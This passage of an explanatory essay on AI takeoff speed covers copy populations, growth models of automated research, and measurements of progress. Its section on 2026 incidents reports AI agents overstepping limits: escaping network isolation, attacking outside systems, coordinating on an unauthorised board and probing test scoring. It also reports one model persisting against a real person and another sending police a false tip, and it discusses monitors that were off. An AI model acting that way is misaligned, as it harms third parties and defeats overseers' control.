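The commenter who imagined slow computers objected instead that a fast population equal to all of humanity but with perfect coordination is "literally a superintelligence", so the post had stopped discussing human-level AI. This is a fair criticism. Each copy is human-level compared with one person, but the population as a whole may be far more capable than any human organisation. Evidence that the population would be dangerous is therefore not evidence that people couldn't contain a single copy running at human speed.

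The objection is less helpful to a laboratory that wants to use its AI, because running many copies makes the AI valuable as well as hard to supervise. Karnofsky expected companies to run huge numbers of copies for profit. This population would still differ from a transhuman AI, because people could understand any one of the copies' plans if they had enough time. The difficulty is mainly the amount of work to check.

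Many people reply to Karnofsky's scenario that someone could turn the computers off. He agreed that this would make things harder for the AIs but thought a large population of them would probably find a way to protect itself, for instance with the help of human allies. His scenario assumes that companies have already spread AI throughout the economy and perhaps even given it control of robots and weapons. A laboratory that kept every copy in one building would be in a much better position. Karnofsky worried about that case too, because a single AI that got out would have little competition for computers to copy itself onto.

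### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI companies found that their own agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, had accessed external systems without authorisation. None of the models was transhuman overall, but several were very good at breaking into computer systems.

The largest known incident happened at OpenAI in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could attack software, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. The agents got past both restrictions and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20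 July, after a security alert on 19 July.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at the company and took no payment from it, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks, and they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. The investigators relied on AI to analyse most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts and warned that it had probably made errors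 they did not catch.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. If the first human-level systems resemble them, they will be faster and more numerous than the LessWrong commenter suggested.

The incident is also some of the best evidence so far on whether copies of an AI would act together. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of the same research model. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. But they also clashed and interfered with each other's work. OpenAI quotes agents that refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of one model can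 evidently cooperate on a large scale without anyone telling them to, though they fell well short of the perfect coordination the LessWrong discussion imagined.

The incident does not show how well a determined effort to contain the agents would have worked. OpenAI had left out several safeguards it uses in its public products, and it was not running its monitors for dangerous reasoning on these tests. As early as late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs or failed to act on them. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI not to assess the safeguards, so their report cannot show how much difference better safeguards would have made.

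OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes six runs, dating back to April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500. Although any single run is unlikely to fail at that rate, a laboratory that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect even very rare failures to happen.

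These tests were supposed to have no internet access, and the instructions told Claude that it had none. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape and no case in which Claude copied itself out. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how strong a closed barrier would be, but they show how easily people can believe they have contained an AI when they haven't. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

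The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better, though it cautioned that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. It first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the models had also reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

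Mythos 5's attempted attack on the software project came from a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model had no barrier to get past, but it went far beyond its task. AISI and Anthropic investigated and published their findings on 23 October. According to Kumari, AISI found that the model continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack failed. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses for general release, but a laboratory that relies on an AI to respect its instructions would find the model's persistence more worrying than an open connection.

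More cases came to light in the autumn. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case of unauthorised access by an Anthropic model. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reported that a further Anthropic review had found unintended actions on federal, state and local government sites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, was told to perform example tasks on random web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A model can evidently cause trouble outside the laboratory without being especially capable or trying to break in anywhere.

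In later tests by OpenAI, the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT made the model over a hundred times less likely to break into computer systems. The company also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These figures support the view that people can control such systems much better than OpenAI did in July. But they are the company's own, and it had improved its monitoring with hindsight. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the outside investigation, also wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. An AI that was trying to hide its intentions would be harder for the same monitors to catch.

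## Why self-improvement might be fast or slow

After the incidents of 2026, people had weeks to work out from the records what had gone wrong. In a hard takeoff, they would not have that time. Premise 2 of the critics' argument is that self-improvement will produce a hard takeoff, because each improvement will speed up the next. But even if each improvement speeds up the next, the takeoff may be slow, because accelerating progress can start very slowly.

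### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed of a takeoff, or the rate at which a system's intelligence grows, as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a laboratory doubles its effort but further improvement becomes twice as hard, progress continues at the same rate.

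Until AI reaches roughly human level, people supply nearly all the optimization power. After that, the AI supplies more and more of it, so optimization power rises with the AI's intelligence. If it rises in proportion and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with every doubling taking the same time. The doublings get shorter if recalcitrance falls and longer if it rises, even when the AI supplies all the optimization power.

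Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around human level, partly because once an AI could read as well as a person, it could quickly absorb most of what people have written. Language models already have much of this gain, since developers train them on a large part of the internet from the start. The ratio can't be used to make forecasts, because nobody has a unit for intelligence or recalcitrance. Economists use a similar model whose quantities they can at least try to estimate.

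### The research model

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. The standard model is

growth rate of S = c · R<sup>λ</sup> · S<sup>−β</sup>

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding effort at any one time speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps must wait for others. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the effort to progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless effort increases. R<sup>λ</sup> therefore corresponds to optimization power, and S<sup>β</sup> to recalcitrance.

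While people do the research, R depends mostly on hiring. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, R rises with S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to S<sup>λ−β</sup>, so it rises over time if λ is larger than β. This condition is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to software research, or the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

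Suppose that β is 1 and that the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts six months. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13 percent shorter | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 15 percent longer | 21 months | 121 months |

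At r = 1.2, progress accelerates throughout, but the ten doublings still take almost three years. Sotala and Yampolskiy would count that as a hard takeoff, while Goertzel and Bugaj, who had months in mind, would not.

The totals also depend on how long the first doubling takes. If it took six days instead of six months, the ten doublings would take 35, 60 or 121 days, and the longest of these is the case in which progress keeps slowing down. Knowing whether r is above or below 1 is therefore not enough to tell whether there would be a hard takeoff.

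Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The last row of the table is a counterexample, since AI does all the research there and progress still slows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that full automation is not sufficient. They use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Growth in the first row would do that if it continued forever, because its doubling times never total more than 46 months. Real software has limits, so r must eventually fall below 1, though a takeoff could go very far before then.

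A thousandfold gain in efficiency could simply mean a thousand times as many copies of the same AI, so it does not by itself make an AI transhuman. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cite Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a million times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) might give a developer a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. If that is roughly right, the human-level window lasts for many doublings, and its length in months depends on both r and the starting pace.

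### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could go from unimportant to far more powerful than everyone else, perhaps within weeks or hours. His main argument was that an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own mind, whereas people have never been able to improve their own brains. Writing, science and computers each helped with later inventions, but people made all of them with much the same brain.

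*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the crucial quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrates it with the nuclear reactor built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that caused fission led to an average of 1.0006 in the next generation. The reaction took two minutes to double because it couldn't grow without the small share of neutrons that came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. A multiplier barely above 1 can produce slow or extremely fast growth depending on how long each cycle takes, which is also why the first doubling matters so much in the table.

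Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, understood the atoms well enough to predict when the reaction would become self-sustaining. Yudkowsky argued that nobody understands how minds improve nearly as well. A laboratory that relied on a smooth trend continuing would be like a physicist who kept adding uranium without knowing when the reaction would become self-sustaining.

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that the returns might be high. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not require exponentially more selection. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also described the opposite possibility, an "intelligence fizzle". On most interesting problems in computer science, steady gains in performance require exponentially more computing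 power, and an AI that faced such returns would soon stop improving. Human evolution and these computer science problems both differ from AI research, so the arguments make both high and low returns plausible without showing which to expect.

A jump could also come from hardware. If computers are plentiful when someone writes the software for AGI, it could immediately run in thousands or millions of copies, which Sotala and Yampolskiy call a hardware overhang. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies on the computers used for training are an example. Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a speed explosion, in which an AI designs a faster chip, runs on it and designs the next one sooner. If the first chip took two years and each later one half as long as the one before, the whole series would take four years. Someone still has to manufacture the chips, so this works only if machines can do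 most of that too.

Hanson replied that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements, which spread among competitors. He also doubted that one clever design could replace the enormous stock of knowledge a capable mind needs. To pull far ahead, a single project would have to outdo the research of the rest of the world. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Hall argued similarly that a lone AGI would do better to trade with others than to develop everything itself, although a community of trading AGIs could still leave people behind.

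Hanson argued against a local jump, but he still expected fast growth. Yudkowsky cites his prediction that an economy with cheap artificial workers would double every one to twelve months, compared with roughly every twenty years for the present world economy. If it doubled every month, people would have little time to study human-level AI even if no single system took over. The close competition among AI companies in 2026 looks more like Hanson's picture than like one project far ahead of all others. But humans did most of the work on those companies' systems, so this is weak evidence about what happens once AI does the research.

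### Gradual takeoff and automated research

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that takeoff would probably be gradual. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years would be extremely fast by historical standards, so people might not have decades to prepare even in a slow takeoff, though they would see large effects before the fastest changes.

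His main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at AI research, someone will build one that is slightly worse. That one will already be worth a lot of money, so companies will use it, and research will speed up. By the time the better AI arrives, it will be competing with a world that already has AI nearly as good and is changing quickly, so its advantage will be smaller.

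People who expect a sudden jump in AI ability often point to chimpanzees, whose brains are fairly similar to ours but who never built a technological society. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. A modest change in what evolution selected for could therefore produce a huge gain in those abilities. AI developers are always trying to improve useful abilities, so they are less likely to find one that everybody has neglected.

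In a written discussion with Christiano that LessWrong published in 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that weaker AI would transform the economy first, because regulation and entrenched habits keep new technology out of much of it. He also thought that some inventions do little until they pass a threshold, so a slightly worse version may be nearly useless.

The point about regulation is a problem for Christiano's definition more than for his main argument. Few rules prevent an AI company from using its own models in research, so progress could speed up gradually inside laboratories even if economic output barely changed. The people there would have some warning, although outsiders might not. The point about thresholds would matter more if there were a reason to think that AI research has one. One candidate is the moment when r passes 1, but the table shows that an r slightly above 1 produces only gentle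 acceleration, so a sudden takeoff would need a much larger r or a very short first doubling.

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that AI could improve AI without the single self-rewriting agent of the usual account. AI development consists of tasks such as preparing data, proposing designs, training models and testing them. Specialised AI systems could take over these tasks one by one and pass their results to one another and to human developers. The collection would improve, including its ability to improve AI, although no system in it modified itself or had long-term plans.

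This would not necessarily slow the takeoff. In the research model, a thousand specialised systems produce the same growth as one agent if they supply the same research effort. Drexler's version helps more with control, because developers can examine each product before they use it in the next round. But inspecting everything will limit the speed, and a company in a hurry may automate the inspections too.

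### Work that still needs people

Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that when people and AI share research, cutting the human part from 50 percent to 1 percent could make development "ninety-nine times faster". But if AI does its share instantly, the time for each advance is proportional to the human share, so this cut makes research only 50 times as fast. They may have been comparing the final stage with research done entirely by people. Research would then be 100 times as fast, which is ninety-nine times faster if one counts only the increase.

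The gain is smaller if the AI also takes time. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a whole task speeds up when one part of it does. If people do a share h of the original work and AI does the rest s times as fast as people would, the overall speed is 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times the original. When AI is ten times as fast, cutting h from 50 to 1 percent raises the speed from 1.8 to 9.2 times the original, about a fivefold gain. When AI is a hundred times as fast, the same cut gives about a twenty-five-fold gain.

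Most of the acceleration comes late in the process of automation. If AI does its share of the work instantly, cutting the human share from 2 percent to 1 percent doubles the speed of research, just as cutting it from 100 percent to 50 percent does. A laboratory could automate nine tenths of its research and be only ten times as fast, then automate most of the remainder within a year and be surprised by the speedup.

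How quickly AI takes over the last tasks that only people can do depends on the kind of progress it makes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency, which let the same hardware do more of the research that AI can already do, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, meaning that a surplus of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. If a laboratory has a million artificial programmers and one person who chooses the experiments, it will mostly be waiting for that person, and making the programmers more efficient won't help much. The r in the basic model does not distinguish between the two kinds of progress, so it can make a takeoff look easier than it would be if most of the gains were in efficiency.

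Cunningham and colleagues describe how uneven automation could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each of which uses half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Growth would also end soon if a process were already near its limit. If the code that runs on the chips already achieves 50 percent of the possible speed, AI can at most double its speed, however intelligent it is. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making existing software run faster, and less with the basic design of models, where checking takes many.

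### Computing power for experiments

AI laboratories need computers both to test ideas and to run artificial researchers. If the supply of computers is fixed, a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers can run only a thousandth as many experiments per researcher. How much this matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if more of one input can largely make up for less of another, and below 1 if research needs both.

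If the elasticity is one half, for example, and researchers and computing power start out equally important, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the effective research effort if computing power stayed fixed. With an elasticity of exactly 1, effort has no ceiling, but each additional researcher adds less than the one before.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, so the spending data showed how strongly the companies shifted from one to the other. The estimate was 2.58, which means computing and human thought replace each other easily. An explosion would then be possible if r exceeds 1.

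But AI models also grew, so each experiment on a model near the frontier required more computing power. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu measured the number of such experiments a company could run, rather than its total computing power. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments. For any elasticity below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware would require a negative β, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software improves. Growth could then explode even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

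The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an input. The data also include only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third as large as the computing used to train models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent, which would make the computing for experiments nine times as large as that for training. A wrong ratio doesn't distort the results if it stays constant, but nobody knows whether it did, and the second result is especially sensitive to a change.

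What the second result means also depends on how well researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test on a model a thousandth of the size reliably predicts what would happen at full size, the laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. A fixed advantage of this sort does not change the condition for an explosion, but the limit would keep moving if AI became steadily better at predicting large results from small tests.

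Hardware may not stay fixed either. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can help sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. They expect this loop to be slower because factories and power stations take time to build. Growth that depends on them is more likely to take years than weeks.

### Experiments that take time

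Physical experiments take time however intelligent the experimenter is. Luuk (2026) argued in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that a transhuman AI would start with the knowledge of its time and would have to test new ideas, which it could do only as fast as the physical world allows. If developing a new material takes twenty consecutive three-month experiments, the work takes five years, even if the AI chooses every experiment perfectly.

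Luuk simulated agents that search for improvements by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents are more likely to choose a useful hypothesis, but a test takes the same time whichever agent runs it. One agent's largest possible speed-up over another is therefore the ratio of their chances of deliberately picking the best hypothesis instead of choosing at random. An agent that always picks the best hypothesis can be at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time. In the simulations, even the agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting, where tests were a hundred times faster.

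Intelligence helps most when good ideas are rare. In the simulation, a very intelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one when every hypothesis was a real possibility, but 7.5 times as fast when three quarters were useless. The gap grew mainly because the ordinary agent wasted more time. The intelligent agent's time hardly changed, going from 12 steps to 13. Luuk concludes that a large advantage over people does not imply rapid progress in absolute terms.

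This argument works well against takeoff stories that depend on new physical technology. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that designs proteins, orders them from online laboratories, and uses them to build molecular machines. Some of these laboratories delivered within 72 hours, but the plan would succeed quickly only if a few rounds of testing were enough, and Luuk gives reasons to doubt that.

Luuk's simulation assumes that intelligence never shortens tests, so its result is not evidence for that claim. A better scientist may design one experiment that replaces five, or run several side by side. AI research is also largely digital, and Luuk accepts that trial and error can be very fast there. The result therefore limits how fast AI software could improve less than it limits how fast an improved AI could change the physical world. An AI would still have to wait for a two-month training run to finish,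 but a more efficient method could shorten the next one.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that the returns to software research might be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research. Davidson and Houlden then estimated how large and fast the acceleration might be. They started from the research institute Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, and adjusted it in five steps.

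| What the step accounts for | Estimate of r after it |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer have ever larger hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns will probably have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

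Several of these steps rest on judgement, and a single one can decide whether r is above 1. The first adjustment doubles the estimate because a more capable AI is also a better researcher. Without it, the other steps would give an r of about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and gave about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at first. They also assumed that the elasticity between computing and thought is exactly 1, so the second result of Whitfill and Wu would undermine the forecast.

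To estimate the starting pace, they imagined replacing every researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. This would provide 900 times as much thought, but they expected software research to speed up only about eightfold, with a range from 2 to 32. A version of their model with typical values gives a speedup of about fifteenfold, with a factor of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers and a factor of 5.5 from having each of them think 30 times as fast. They chose a lower figure because weaker AI will probably have found the easiest improvements already.

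With their central values, the starting pace matters far more than whether r is above 1. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would shorten the first doubling to about eleven days. Their exponents are much smaller than those in the table with the six-month doubling, so at r = 1.2 each doubling is only about 3 percent shorter than the one before. If r stayed constant, ten doublings would take a little over three months at r = 1.2 and a little under five at r = 0.8. The initial speed-up is therefore at least as important as r in judging whether there will be time to learn from human-level AI.

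After accounting for limits on how good software can become, Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of ordinary AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance for ten years. They called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warned that every input is uncertain, which makes the results uncertain too. They also assumed that nobody would pause to check whether the new systems are safe.

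More recent figures have not settled the value of r. If conditions are steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that efficiency has improved by a factor of about 3, 3.5 or 10 a year, depending partly on whether one counts only the main training or everything developers do. They also report that staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of two to three a year, while the number of chips grew by a factor of about 3.3. If total effort tripled each year, the three efficiency estimates would imply an r of about 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1. They list another estimate, a factor of 2.5 a year for the main training of the largest models, which would imply 0.8. These calculations are rough, and companies publish almost nothing about how much computing their artificial researchers use.

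Cunningham and colleagues therefore also asked how much each gain in AI ability helps research now. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each additional point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. They see evidence that this figure has been rising and do not rule out that it will pass 15 percent soon, but they stress that both the model and the data are very uncertain.

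Even self-sustaining acceleration might not produce a transhuman AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. Automated research might progress rapidly on problems where a computer can check the answer, while judgement about people or business improved much more slowly for lack of good data. Chalmers's argument needs gains in the self-amplifying ability G to also raise the other ability H. If that link is weak, AI research could take off while many of the AI's other abilities stayed near human level for years.

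## What measurements and forecasts say about takeoff speed

If AI were speeding up its own development enough to sustain the acceleration, equal gains in ability would take less and less time even if companies stopped hiring and buying chips. But staff, chips and help from AI have all grown together, so the measurements show how fast AI is improving much more clearly than they show why.

### Time horizons

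METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time of tasks at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people an hour, though it may finish one in five minutes.

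In METR's figures from January 2026, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reached about twelve hours.

The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on which models one includes. METR (2026) did not retest the earliest models on its current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, so for the full period it combined old results with new ones. The table gives the different estimates, and its last column shows what a 16-hour horizon would become after two years at each rate, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

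| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | 16 hours becomes, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 5 weeks of work |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 4.6 months |
| AISI, for the 80 percent horizon | 4.2 months | 7-fold | 5 months |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 2.4 years |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) discusses an extrapolation of roughly the fastest trend, which tentatively suggests that AI will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The date does not depend much on the fastest trend, since the two middle rows of the table also imply that AI will be able to do tasks of several months by the spring of 2028. But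 a model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and most real research is less tidy than METR's tasks.

METR's measurements stop being reliable for tasks longer than about 16 hours. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" that length, the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new results, also says that METR may measure a model long after its release or not at all. These limits matter for studying takeoff because AI's reported share of AI research grew most after the spring of 2026. METR's existing tasks could not have shown whether the doubling time halved or doubled that summer.

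### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Other tests have the same problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that models now reach top scores within months on tests meant to challenge them for years. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by putting models and tests on one scale. A model scores higher if it does well on tests on which other models do poorly, so the index can keep rising after older tests become too easy, as long as someone adds harder ones.

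According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40 percent, in October 2024. The two measures are built differently, but both show faster progress from 2024.

AI's help with research probably did not cause the speed-up, which came too early. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code did not appear until February 2025. In a METR experiment in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, though the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. Epoch AI points out that the speed-up roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

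If reinforcement learning was the cause, the faster pace may not last. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Companies can increase a new kind of training many times over within a year while it uses few of their chips, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

Progress on the index neither slowed nor sped up further in the year when AI took over most of the coding at some leading companies. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024. This is some of the best evidence against a large speed-up so far. It isn't conclusive, because help from AI may have made up for shrinking gains from other sources.

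Ordinary growth in resources could also account for this pace. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 points to the index. They cite yearly growth by a factor of four to five in training compute and about three in software efficiency. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of 12 to 15 a year, which would add 16 to 18 points. This estimate is rough, since the same calculation would predict too fast a rise before 2024.

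A short burst of acceleration would be hard to see in Epoch's index. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range spans nearly seven points, or about half a year of progress, so the index shows changes that last for years much more clearly than recent ones.

One example of this difficulty is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's own scores on the index put well above the earlier trend. The commentary *Over eight months of progress in two* considers several explanations for the jump. Mythos Preview may simply be larger than its predecessors, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also optimise more for its internal tests, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch's. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and got a smaller jump, but the commentary found signs of errors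 in his conversion.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside AI companies. Almost all of that evidence is self-reported.

Anthropic says that Claude's share of the code it approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Its R&D Automation Index goes beyond code and estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues recount that this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the models' mistakes about who did what could have affected the result.

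OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. GovAI's summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues repeats the company's report that its systems routinely do such tasks. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's claim and Naam's reading could both be right, since a system can pass a fixed threshold without improving much that year.

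Other figures show how much the companies rely on AI. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The increase suggests that the company finds the AI useful, but it doesn't measure how much more research the company produces as a result. The share could also have started very low, for example rising from 0.1 to 10 percent.

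Anthropic has tested Claude's judgement as well as its coding, by comparing its choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. This matters for takeoff because choosing what to try next is one of the tasks most likely to slow a laboratory that has automated its programming.

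### Why a larger share need not mean faster progress

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two interpretations of these figures. Some observers think they look like the beginning of Good's feedback loop. Others compare using AI for research to the earlier switch from machine code to modern programming languages. Programs called compilers have written nearly all machine code for decades, but nobody concludes that they do nearly all the programming, because people moved on to the work that remained.

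If the 26 percent in Anthropic's index is a share of the time people would otherwise have spent, and Claude now does that work instantly, people still have to do the other 74 percent. That alone would make research at most 35 percent faster (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). Claude also helps people with the remaining work, which would increase the gain, while waiting for experiments to finish would reduce it.

When AI speeds up work, it also creates more work for people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world needs a plan to hit the brakes*, human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much code. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay by an outside observer, says that AI-written code is generally sloppier and that sometimes nobody understands how it fits into the rest of a system. It also says that much AI research consists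 of small, separate experiments, where unreliable code is seldom a disaster and matters less than it would in a bank.

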